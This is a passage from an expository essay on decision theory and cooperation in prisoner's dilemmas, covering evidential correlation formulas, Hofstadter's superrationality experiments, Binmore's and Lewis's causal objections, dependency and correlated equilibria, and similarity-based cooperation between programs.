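The top of the fraction is the share of pairs in which the two people choose differently. The bottom is what that share would be if people were paired at random. The table shows what a match rate of 82 per cent implies at different levels of cooperation.

| Share of people who cooperate | Mismatches expected by chance | Δ when 82% of pairs match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | .64 |
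| 70% | 42% | .57 |
| 80% | 32% | .44 |
| 90% | 18% | 0 |

If Ruth put .82 into the formula with the threshold of 5/7, she would cooperate in all four populations. In the last two, that would be a mistake by evidential decision theory's own standard. Where 90 per cent of people cooperate, cooperating is worth $2.70 to her and defecting is worth $4.60. Where 80 per cent cooperate, cooperating is worth about $2.66 and defecting about $2.80.

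A rule that Fischer and Savranevski describe for repeated games can lead to this mistake. A player estimates the probability of a match from the share of earlier rounds in which the two players chose alike, then compares it with the threshold. If both have always cooperated, her estimate will be 100 per cent, and under the rule she should keep cooperating. She may have other reasons to do so in a repeated game, such as fear of retaliation, but her record contains no evidence about what the other player would do if she defected.

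Descriptions of similarity can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language models play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and consider how similarly the other player reasons. One model, Kimi K2.6, calculated that both choices had the same expected payoff at 50 per cent similarity. That is correct if "50 per cent" means that the other player copies the model's choice half the time and otherwise chooses independently, which makes Δ one half. If it means that the two players' choices match half the time, whichever choice the model makes, then Δ is 0, and the expected payoff is 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating.

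Some conditional probabilities are undefined when a player is already certain what she will do. If she is certain to cooperate, for example, the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by her probability of defecting, which is zero. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* avoids this by giving every act a small positive probability and letting some of those probabilities shrink towards zero. Δ is then the limit of the difference.

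### How knowledge of other people weakens the link

In Neal's model, a player's own choice is a small sample from a population whose rate of cooperation she does not know. How much she should learn from it depends on what she believed beforehand.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. Every number of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely at first, so the chance of drawing a blue chip is one half. Drawing a blue chip rules out an urn with no blue chips and makes mostly blue urns more likely. The probability that the urn holds 80 blue chips, for example, rises from .0099 to .0158. Averaging over all the possible urns with these new probabilities gives a chance of about two thirds that another draw will be blue.

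A uniform prior means that every proportion is equally likely at the start. With this prior, after n draws of which k were blue, the probability that the next chip will be blue is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The psychologist Robyn Dawes applied this formula in 1989 to people's predictions about each other. If a player counts her own choice as a single draw, she should give her partner a 2/3 chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 1/3 chance if she defects, so Δ is 1/3.

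Now suppose that she has already observed n other people, k of whom cooperated. Her own choice is one more observation. If she cooperates, the probability that her partner will is (k + 2)/(n + 3), and if she defects, it is (k + 1)/(n + 3). So

Δ = 1/(n + 3)

The result does not depend on k, so her own choice loses the same amount of evidential force whether the people she observed were generous or selfish.

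(Neal's figure of 9 percentage points for Alice, who knows as much as if she had watched ten people, fits this pattern. A uniform prior carries as much weight as two observations, so her ten correspond to eight observed choices, and both methods give 1/11.)

In Ruth's game, even complete ignorance does not justify cooperating, because a match probability of 2/3 is below the threshold of 5/7. Cooperating is worth $2.00 and defecting is worth $2.33. In Oesterheld's and Lewis's games, an evidential decision theorist with a uniform prior starts out cooperating, but the number of people she observes before she stops differs greatly between the two games. Positive numbers in the table mean that cooperating is better.

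| Choices observed | Δ | Advantage of cooperating, Oesterheld's game | Advantage of cooperating, Lewis's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .333 | $7.67 | $332,333 |
| 4 | .143 | $0.43 | $141,857 |
| 5 | .125 | −$0.25 | $124,000 |
| 997 | .001 | −$4.96 | $0 |

Observing five choices is enough to make defecting best in the 20-player game, while under Lewis's sums it takes almost a thousand. These figures assume that the people observed are not playing. If a player learns the choices of some of her 19 fellow players, four are enough, because her choice can then be evidence only about the remaining 15.

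The value of 1/3 depends heavily on the uniform prior. More generally, if the player's uncertainty about the cooperation rate has a mean of μ and a variance of v, then

Δ = v / (μ(1 − μ))

A uniform prior has a variance of 1/12 and a mean of 1/2, so Δ is 1/3. For the bag of coins, half of which land heads 90 per cent of the time and half 10 per cent, Δ is .64, the gap between 82 and 18 per cent. Someone who is convinced that everybody will make the same choice, but has no idea which, has a Δ of 1. But if she is sure that between 30 and 40 per cent of people cooperate, and considers every rate in that range equally likely, her Δ is only about .004, which is enough for Lewis's game but far too little for Oesterheld's.

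Krueger and Clement call uniform priors the most cautious assumption for someone in complete uncertainty. Few people are that uncertain about how others behave. An adult who has seen people share bills, queue for buses and pay or dodge fares has some idea how often they cooperate, though this may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar game with boxes and buttons. A Δ of 1/3 is therefore better understood as the value ignorance alone would justify than as an estimate for real pairs of people.

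The calculation also assumes that each person's choice is equally informative about everyone else's, which would be wrong for Ruth and her duplicate. Ruth could watch a thousand strangers play and know the general rate of cooperation almost exactly, but she could still infer from her own choice what her duplicate will do. Knowing the general rate removes the part of the correlation that comes from uncertainty about people in general, but not the part that comes from similarities specific to two people.

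### The postal worker and precommitment

Oesterheld's postal worker forecasts that only one of the other 19 participants will cooperate. If a participant trusts him, her own choice gives her almost no evidence about what the others will do, and she has no reason to cooperate. She can expect $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, so she defects.

The worker has also told the other participants his forecasts, and nearly all of them have reacted as she did. If everyone defects, they get $5 each, when they would have got $38 each by all cooperating. A forecast that all 19 others will cooperate would not have helped the group either, because a participant who hears it still gets more by defecting, $43 against $38. Oesterheld, adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's, concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Each player is right to use the information once she has it, but all of them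 would be better off if nobody had it.

He replies that a player should commit to cooperating, whatever the forecast, before she hears it. At that point she does not know what the others will do, and her decision is evidence about whether similar players will commit. If they all commit, the worker will have no defections to forecast. A player who commits therefore has reason to expect better news than one who does not.

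Oesterheld goes further and argues that people should act as they would have committed themselves to act, even if they never thought of making a commitment. He calls this feature of a decision theory "updatelessness" and illustrates it with a bet in which nobody else has to choose. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks for $100. If it lands heads, he pays $10,000, but only to someone who he predicts would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. An updateless reasoner still pays, and she ignores the postal worker and cooperates for the same reason.

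The argument for making a commitment in advance is stronger than the argument for acting as though one had made it. An ordinary evidential decision theorist can accept the first, because her decision is informative before the forecast. Once she has heard the forecast without having committed, the formula that favored cooperation favors defection. To follow Oesterheld's advice at that stage, she would have to adopt a different theory, one that evaluates her choice as if she hadn't heard the forecast. Her commitment also has to be correlated with the other players' commitments. If she alone had thought of committing, she would cooperate with 18 defectors and lose $5.

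### Could cooperating make others less likely to cooperate?

If some people tend to do the opposite of what I do, my cooperating would be evidence that they won't cooperate. Enough of these negative links could outweigh the positive ones and make N × Δ × b negative. Oesterheld answers that a group can contain only a sharply limited amount of negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. So even among three people, the links can all be perfectly positive but not all perfectly negative.

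He states the limit in terms of covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Score each person 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In a group of n people, the average covariance between two different members cannot be lower than

−1 / (4(n − 1))

Oesterheld gives no proof, but a short one follows from the fact that a variance is never negative. The total number of cooperators is the sum of the n scores, so its variance equals the sum of their variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Each score is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the n variances add up to at most n/4. Since the variance of the total cannot be negative, the covariances must add up to at least −n/4. Dividing this by n(n − 1) gives the bound on the average covariance. *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* uses the same method to show that the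 average correlation cannot be below −1/(n − 1).

If everyone in the group is equally likely to cooperate, the bound means that the average Δ cannot be below −1/(n − 1). A typical member who cooperates can therefore expect at most one fewer cooperator among the others than if she defects. This would happen if 20 players always produced exactly ten cooperators, since a cooperator would have nine cooperators among the others and a defector would have ten. In Oesterheld's game, that difference would cost a cooperator $2 on top of the $5 she gives up. At the other extreme, if all 20 are sure to choose alike, she can expect 19 more cooperators when she cooperates than when she defects, which is worth $38 to her.

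The bound applies to the average member, not to every individual. If 19 people always choose alike and a twentieth always does the opposite, his cooperating means that all the others defect. Oesterheld accepts that someone with reason to think he is such an exception could not rely on the bound. The bound also doesn't show that any positive correlation exists, since a group whose choices are independent satisfies it too.

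To argue that the correlation is positive, Oesterheld appeals to how people would react to evidence. Suppose someone thinks an argument for cooperating persuades about one in a thousand of the people who consider it, and then learns that it persuaded one of them, picked at random. She would presumably raise her estimate a little, and it would be strange to lower it. Oesterheld allows that some eccentrics might reason as others do and then reverse the conclusion, but he expects evolution to have produced very few of them.

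## Are two players alike simply because both are rational?

Ruth and her duplicate think alike because they share a past. Neal's two embezzlers can learn about each other from their own choices because neither knows how people of their type behave. Some writers have argued that players need much less in common. They claim that two strangers who are both rational, and who know this about each other, will decide alike whenever they face the same choice, and that each can rely on this when deciding.

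Lawrence Davis's argument of 1977 is of this kind, and philosophers call it the symmetry argument. Suppose a rational stranger takes the duplicate's place in Ruth's game. The argument then has five steps:

1. Only one of the two acts is rational.
2. Ruth and the stranger are both rational, so each will do whatever is rational, and both know this.
3. They face the same choice with the same payoffs, so the act that is rational for one is rational for the other.
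4. They will therefore both cooperate or both defect.
5. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, so it is rational to cooperate.

The best-known advocate of this reasoning is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who named it "superrationality" in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his columns for *Scientific American*. A superrational player chooses on the assumption that equally rational players will all reach the same answer. Each player must also assume that the others are rational, that they assume everyone else is rational, and so on without end. A player who suspects that the others have missed the symmetry has no superrational reason to cooperate.

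Hofstadter knew that "if I cooperate, everyone will" sounds like a belief in voodoo. He replied with a story about a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone is about to seal an answer of 49 when she checks her work and corrects it to 39. Her correction doesn't change the other answers, but she now expects them to be 39. He thinks a player who reasons her way from defecting to cooperating should likewise change her mind about what the others have already written.

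The shared answer can also be to randomise. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", 20 people may each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets it unless exactly one person claims. If all 20 reason alike and choose without randomising, either everyone claims or no one does, and nobody gets the money. Superrational players each roll a 20-sided die and claim only if it lands on one particular face, so the chance that someone wins is about 38 per cent. Randomising doesn't help in Ruth's game, because if both players cooperate with the same probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest, at $3, when p is 1.

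### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the problem on 20 friends. He sent each of them a letter asking them to phone in a "C" or a "D" that day without consulting anyone, and to try only to get as much money as possible for themselves. Each answer would be played against those of the other 19 players. The payoffs were the same as Ruth's, and the magazine provided the money. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95, and the others would get $54 each.

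Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Given what the others did, any cooperator would have earned $39 by defecting.

Several defectors gave some version of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the letter to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh started out much as Hofstadter had hoped, by assuming that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. But he then treated that number as fixed and defected.

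Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than trick someone else into buying it. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Even these answers disappointed Hofstadter, because he thought Dennett and Brenner had cooperated for the wrong reasons.

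The symmetry argument applies only to players who are confident of each other's rationality, so the result does not refute it. The letter said that the recipients were all "about equally bright", and Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph stressing that they were all rational and all knew it. A recipient who expected most of the others to defect had no superrational reason to cooperate. Someone who knew in advance that the split would be 14 to 6 would also learn almost nothing about the others from her own answer. Still, the result is awkward for the comparison with arithmetic. If cooperation follows from reason as plainly as 39 does, it is odd that so many able people missed it. They included the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had made his name studying repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

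Hofstadter's second trial avoided part of this difficulty because players could read the argument first. The column that explained superrationality also announced a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Their best shared policy was for each to send in a single entry with probability 1 in 6,667, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000.

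More than 2,000 postcards arrived. Readers claimed one entry on 1,133 of them, a million on 33, and a googolplex, a number far too long to write out, on 14. The prize shrank to nothing. We can't tell from the postcards how many readers followed the superrational policy, since nearly all who did would have sent nothing, though a few wrote in to say they had followed it. But the postcards show that publishing the argument was not enough to make the group act on it.

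### Binmore's objection

Game theorists generally accept that two rational players in the same position will make the same choice in Ruth's game. In standard treatments, they assume that both players are rational and know this about each other, and they predict that both will defect. But they reject the last step, in which Ruth compares only the two matching outcomes.

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this step the "fallacy of the twins", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1994 book for an extended rebuttal of the symmetry argument. He objects that even if rational players choose alike, a player who is still working out what is rational cannot ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. An act is rational if it is at least as good as the alternatives, so she has to consider what would happen if she did something else.

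Suppose that cooperating is the rational act. The stranger is rational, so he will cooperate. If Ruth cooperates too, she gets $3, but if she defects, she gets $5. Cooperating is therefore not her best act, and the supposition was wrong. Now suppose that defecting is the rational act. The stranger will defect, and Ruth gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is her best act, so this supposition is consistent. On this account, rational players do act alike, but only because they both defect.

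A defender of the symmetry argument can answer that the test assumes the point in dispute, because it holds the stranger's act fixed while Ruth considers different acts of her own. Ruth has not finished reasoning. If she supposes that she will end up defecting, she is supposing that careful thought about this game leads to defection, in which case it will lead the stranger to defect too. She has considered the unmatched outcomes and judged them very unlikely.

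Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that this belief is coherent, using a small model with two possible states of the world. In one, both players cooperate and get 2 each, and in the other, both defect and get 1 each. In the first state, a player believes that both are cooperating. To work out what would happen if she defected, she considers the only state in which she does, and the other player defects there too. She therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is her best choice given what she believes.

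To rule this out, a critic must add an independence requirement that a player's view of what the other might do stays the same whichever act she supposes she will do. Some theorists consider this part of what it means for two players to choose separately. They argue that the unmatched outcomes remain causally possible even for a player who is certain they won't occur, and that a rational chooser must take them into account. Bonanno replies that the ordinary principles for revising beliefs require logical consistency but don't specify what a player must believe about her opponent.

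The model shows that Ruth may believe the two acts are linked, but not that she should. Common rationality is a fragile basis for the belief, as Hofstadter's arithmetic example shows. He imagines a schoolgirl who has not yet done a division and thinks that if she gets 49, a boy in another county will write down 49 too. That is reasonable at this point. But once she has found that the answer is 39, imagining herself writing 49 means imagining a slip, and she has no reason to think the boy would make the same one.

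The same thing can happen to Ruth. Suppose the symmetry argument convinces her that cooperating is rational, so she expects the stranger to cooperate. By her own reasoning, defecting would then be irrational. The stranger's rationality gives her no reason to think he would defect if she did, so she could expect to get $5 by defecting.

Hofstadter answers this with a story about two friends with identical taste in music. One wants to hear concert A but hopes the other will go to concert B and report on it. The more alike their tastes are, the more useful the report would be, and the less likely the friend is to choose B. In Ruth's case, the thought "he will cooperate, so I can gain by defecting" is itself a piece of reasoning, and if it leads her to defect, it should lead the stranger to defect too.

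The answer works if the stranger responds to temptation as Ruth does, which is a stronger condition than both being rational. Oesterheld distinguishes two versions of the 20-player game. In one, the organiser tells the participants that they are all rational, and in the other, that they think alike about odd decision problems. He prefers to argue from similarity, which he considers more rigorous and easier to apply when nobody can vouch for everyone's rationality. Similarity can link people's mistakes and temptations, whereas rationality links only the conclusions they reach correctly.

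Even a small doubt about the others can undo superrational cooperation. Robert Wolf, a logician and friend of Hofstadter's, illustrated this with another game. Twenty former classmates each sit in front of a button, and anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, holding back is best for each player if the others do the same. But holding back is worth the risk only if the chance that all 19 others do so is above 10 per cent. If the others decide independently, each of them must be at least 89 per cent likely to hold back.

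Wolf said he would push the button. Hofstadter would not, but he saw how a group of clever people could reason their way into pushing. A player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, and this makes her waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". Her hesitation is evidence about the others for the same reason her resolve would be.

### Why Dennis cannot make an exception for himself

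If one player's reasoning can determine what everyone does, he might seem able to choose a rule that pays him more than universal cooperation. In Oesterheld's version of the game, each of 20 participants either gives $2 to each of the others or takes $5. Suppose one of them, Dennis, decides that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If everyone followed it, he would get $43 and the others $36 each, compared with $38 each if everyone cooperated.

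Oesterheld explains that Dennis adopts the rule because it benefits Dennis, which gives no one else a reason to adopt it. Dana, another participant who reasons as he does, will arrive at "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". If all 20 participants make the corresponding exception, everyone defects and gets $5. Acting for a certain reason gives a person evidence only about others who share that reason. Someone who cooperates on superrational grounds against 19 people who make fun of superrationality therefore learns nothing about their choices.

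Two players can therefore "do the same thing" by making different movements. Oesterheld describes a woman, Anna, who hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. Someone who has seen this would expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage it with his right hand. The two actions correspond because each person is treating the injured arm. In Ruth's game the corresponding acts are obvious because the two players' positions are identical. When players' positions differ, it can be unclear which of their acts correspond.

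In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) calls an act superrational if everybody doing it would give every player at least as much as everybody doing any other act. This game has no such act, because one player does best if both go to the boxing and the other does best if both go to the ballet.

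The players could restore the symmetry by describing their options as "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". But if both then choose the same option, they will miss each other. Their best shared policy under this description is for each to toss a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.75, less than either would get by meeting at the other's favourite. The two descriptions fit the evening equally well but lead to different results, so the players cannot use the symmetry argument to decide what to do until they have chosen a description.

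Matching can be a disadvantage even when the players are in identical positions. Tohmé and Viglizzo give an example in which each player gets 1 if the two choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Superrational players can do no better than each toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of one half. Players who choose different options get 1 each, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching alone.

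*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to games in which the players' positions differ, as long as no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Fourny first finds the highest payoff that each player can guarantee herself whatever the other does. He then eliminates every outcome that gives a player less than that, and repeats the process with the outcomes that remain. This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide which of one player's acts correspond to the other's.

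In Ruth's game, each player can guarantee $1 by defecting, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which somebody gets nothing and leaves the two in which the players' choices match. Among these, cooperating guarantees $3, so the second round removes mutual defection, leaving mutual cooperation. One of Fourny's examples, with unequal positions, works the same way. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

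| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player always does best by choosing Bottom, and the column player's best response is Right, so the Nash equilibrium is Bottom-Right, with payoffs of 5 for the row player and 6 for the column player. The procedure starts with the payoffs each player can guarantee, which are 5 for the row player with Bottom and 3 for the column player with Right. Only Top-Left, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Right give both players at least that much. Among these three outcomes, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8. Only Top-Left gives both players at least these new amounts, and it is better for both than the Nash equilibrium.

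Some games have no solution of this kind. Fourny proves that when there is one, it is unique, no other outcome would benefit one player without harming the other, and it matches Hofstadter's answer if the game is symmetric. But Binmore's objection applies to the second round. Cooperating "guarantees" Ruth $3 only because the first round has removed the outcome in which she cooperates and gets nothing. Fourny justifies removing it by assuming that the players would predict each other correctly whatever they chose, so someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the result.

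### Beliefs that link the players' acts

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a way to bring linked choices into game theory without requiring the players to match. A Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. Spohn instead assigns a probability to each combination of acts, so one player's act can be evidence about the other's. The assignment is a "dependency equilibrium" if every act a player might choose has the highest expected payoff for her, when she calculates each act's payoff on the supposition that she does it. Both players then follow the evidential formula, using the same probabilities.

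Suppose Ruth and the stranger both think there is a 98 per cent chance that both will cooperate, a 1 per cent chance that both will defect, a 0.5 per cent chance that only Ruth will cooperate, and a 0.5 per cent chance that only the stranger will. If Ruth cooperates, the stranger is 99.5 per cent likely to do so too. If she defects, he is only 33 per cent likely to cooperate. Cooperating is therefore worth $2.98 to her and defecting $2.33. This is not yet an equilibrium, because each player might still defect even though defecting is worth less.

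If the three small probabilities shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, then in the limit both players are certain to cooperate, cooperating is worth $3, and defecting is still worth $2.33. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. The vanishing probabilities determine what each player would expect if she defected, even though she is certain that she won't.

The link does not have to be very strong. With Ruth's payoffs, mutual cooperation is stable as long as each player thinks the other would have at least a one in two chance of defecting if she herself defected. But mutual defection can also be a dependency equilibrium, provided each thinks the other would have at most a one in three chance of cooperating if she herself cooperated. We can therefore use Spohn's concept to work out which beliefs would make cooperation stable, but not whether two rational strangers should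 hold them.

Robert Aumann's better-known "correlated equilibrium" also lets the players' acts be correlated, but it does not make cooperation stable. In Aumann's model, a mediator picks a combination of acts at random, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player her part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Suppose the mediator always tells Ruth and the stranger to cooperate. Ruth can infer from her instruction that he has received the same one. If he obeys, she gets $3 by obeying and $5 by defecting, so she will disobey.

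Changing the mediator's probabilities makes no difference. Defecting is better for Ruth whatever the stranger has been told to do, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma. Aumann lets a player learn about the other from her instruction, but not from her decision whether to follow it. Under his 1987 definition of rationality, as Bonanno describes it, a player's beliefs about the others likewise stay fixed while she compares her own acts. Spohn's players revise their beliefs with each act they consider, which is why they can reach an equilibrium that Aumann's cannot.

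### Policies that respond to similarity

Similar players can also have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate if each can observe something about how the other decides. Game theorists have studied this with computer programs that play on behalf of the people who submit them and can read each other's code. One successful program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both people submit it, neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other person's program would then defect. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this approach requires access to the full code and very careful agreement on which program to use.

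Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied a less demanding arrangement, in which each program receives only one number measuring how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each person chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if its number is no greater than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. Each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

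If both people choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate. The next table shows one person's result if she lowers her threshold while the other's stays at 1.

| Her threshold | Her program cooperates | The other program cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 3/4 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Lowering her threshold makes her own program defect more often, but it also widens the gap, which makes the other program defect more often. She loses more from the second effect than she gains from the first. She also loses by raising her threshold above 1, since that widens the gap without making her own program defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game between the people who choose the thresholds.

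A causal decision theorist can accept all of this reasoning, because her choice of threshold affects the number the other program sees and therefore what that program does. Oesterheld and colleagues say that analysing the choice from the designers' point of view avoids the philosophical difficulties of asking what the agents themselves should do. But the result depends on the programs being bound by their thresholds. A program that could reconsider after both had seen their numbers would gain by defecting.

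It also depends on the payoffs and on how accurate the measure is. With Ruth's payoffs, where a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the same measure would not sustain full cooperation, because a player could raise her expected payoff from 3 to 3.125 by lowering her threshold to 3/4. Even in the original example, if both people choose thresholds of zero or less, their programs always defect and neither can gain by changing only her own threshold.

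With a suitable measure of difference, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes some unequal outcomes, such as one where one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the best equilibria give both players equal payoffs when the game is symmetric, each act contributes separately to the payoffs, and the measure meets certain conditions, one of which is that copies register as least different. This supports Hofstadter's idea that similar players in identical positions should end up with equal shares, although here they do so by responding to a measurement.

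The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. In 26 runs, two networks started from random settings and took turns adjusting to each other, and they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. After this training, the networks cooperated almost fully. They lost some of that cooperation when they adjusted to each other, but partial cooperation survived in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

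Agents can have a causal reason to cooperate even if they aren't alike. Kovarik and colleagues describe two AI agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma before they choose. If the simulated agents see no simulation of their own, the real agents know they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect. But suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, as do the agents inside that one, and so on, with a small chance at each level that no further simulation runs. An agent then cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it defects inside a simulation, the agents watching may defect in turn, and this can spread up to the real game. Since the agent is probably in a simulation, it does better by cooperating with an opponent who punishes defection in this way.

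All these arrangements need a channel through which one player's way of deciding can affect what the other does, such as readable code, a measurement or a simulation. Hofstadter's friends had no such channel, because they chose in private and could not respond to how anyone else had decided.

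## Is a correlation without causation a reason to act?

Hofstadter's friends could not affect one another's answers, and Ruth and her duplicate can't affect each other's choices either. Even if Ruth is certain that their choices will match, causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether the match is a reason for her to cooperate.

### The causal case for defecting

Ruth cannot change which button the duplicate presses, and she gets more by defecting whichever one it presses. Lewis thought this was reason enough to defect even when the partners are certain to decide alike, because each "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted".

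If a friend who wanted Ruth to get as much money as possible could see into the duplicate's room, he would want Ruth to defect whether he saw the duplicate cooperate or defect. Ruth can work this out without asking him, so to cooperate she must go against what she knows a better-informed friend would want. An evidential decision theorist can reply that Ruth's choice gives the friend no evidence about the duplicate's choice because he has already seen it, just as the players who heard the postal worker's forecast learned nothing from their own choices. Ruth hasn't seen the duplicate's choice, so her own choice is still evidence to her about it.

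Causal decision theorists accept that cooperating would be good news for Ruth, but they deny that this gives her a reason to cooperate. A patient who dreads a test result can put off bad news by leaving the envelope sealed, but that won't make him healthier. Lewis said that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Critics answer by asking why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they're so smart. People who cooperate with their copies leave with $3, while people who defect leave with $1. Lewis replied to the Newcomb's problem version of this taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981). He argued that people who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational" and there was no million in front of them when they chose.

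The same answer applies to copies. A defector's duplicate was going to defect, so the $1 she got was the most she could get. A cooperator got $3 but could have had $5, because her duplicate was going to cooperate. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow's imaginary two-boxer, Chloe, reaches the related conclusion that the mark of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. If we measure what each player creates by comparing her two options, the defector's choice gained her $1 and the cooperator's lost her $2.

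This answer is harder to defend for copies than for Newcomb's predictor. A two-boxer can say that she was unlucky to meet someone who rewards a habit she lacks. In Ruth's game nobody hands out rewards, and a cooperator has a better opportunity because the other player reasoned exactly as she did. Lewis can still insist that she did not influence that player's reasoning. But he must then say that two defectors were each unlucky to be paired with the other, even though they reasoned identically. He called the argument about riches a standoff.

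### Leslie's double

The philosopher John Leslie made the opposite case with a story in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). He crosses a plain and comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical, and he is touching the hand of his double, a perfect replica with left and right reversed. The universe is also deterministic, so the double always does what Leslie does. If Leslie wants to kill a bird on the far side, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird on his own side.

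Leslie grants that he doesn't cause the second death, since the double's arm throws the second stone. When a snake creeps up on the double, the double's own fear makes him run. But Leslie can make sure the second bird dies, because if he threw, the double would throw too. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done. Unlike causing, it works in both directions, since the double equally quasi-causes Leslie's throw. It can also work backwards in time. If a fast computer model of a person has already gone through the choice she now faces, she quasi-causes what the model did.

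To answer the dominance argument, Leslie imagines a prisoner who faces a computer replica of himself on a screen. Each can push a button marked "confess" or one marked "don't", and the payoffs match Lewis's, in minutes of freedom instead of dollars. The prisoner has stuck out his tongue and waved his arms, and the replica has copied everything. Leslie then replaces the replica with an actor who watches the prisoner and tries to imitate him, occasionally failing. The prisoner's choice now influences what the actor does. He can still draw a table of the four outcomes showing that confessing gains him a thousand minutes whatever the actor does. But he would be foolish to confess for that reason, so the table alone cannot justify confessing.

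A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The actor's choice depends causally on the prisoner's and the replica's does not, which is the difference she says matters. Leslie thinks it doesn't matter, because the prisoner can be equally sure of the result in both cases. He extends the point to unreliable replicas, arguing that if a computer fails to match the prisoner 8 per cent of the time, the prisoner has the same reason not to confess whether the failures come from voltage irregularities or from a crude model of him.

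Much depends on how we read "if I were to throw, the double would throw". Suppose Ruth and her duplicate have both defected, and Ruth asks what would have happened if she had cooperated. If she holds the duplicate's choice fixed, she would have got nothing. But she might think she would have cooperated only if her reasoning had gone differently, in which case the duplicate's would have too, and she would have got $3. Philosophers call this second reading "backtracking", because it changes the past to fit the imagined act. In his 2018 review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that people ordinarily use the first reading when they talk about a box in front of them, though the second can become available when a predictor is highly reliable. Causal decision theorists want Ruth to choose by the first reading, while Leslie's claim that he can ensure the double's throw depends on the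 second.

Backtracking also implies more than Leslie accepts. If Ruth had cooperated, her earlier thoughts would have been different, and perhaps their causes would have been too. Leslie denies that a person who smokes could quasi-cause his identical twin to have a gene for some disease. In his view, people can quasi-cause behaviour but never the shared factors that produce it. He doesn't explain why he draws the line there, even though someone in Ruth's position can predict her double's behaviour only because of the factors they share.

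### The chewing-gum objection

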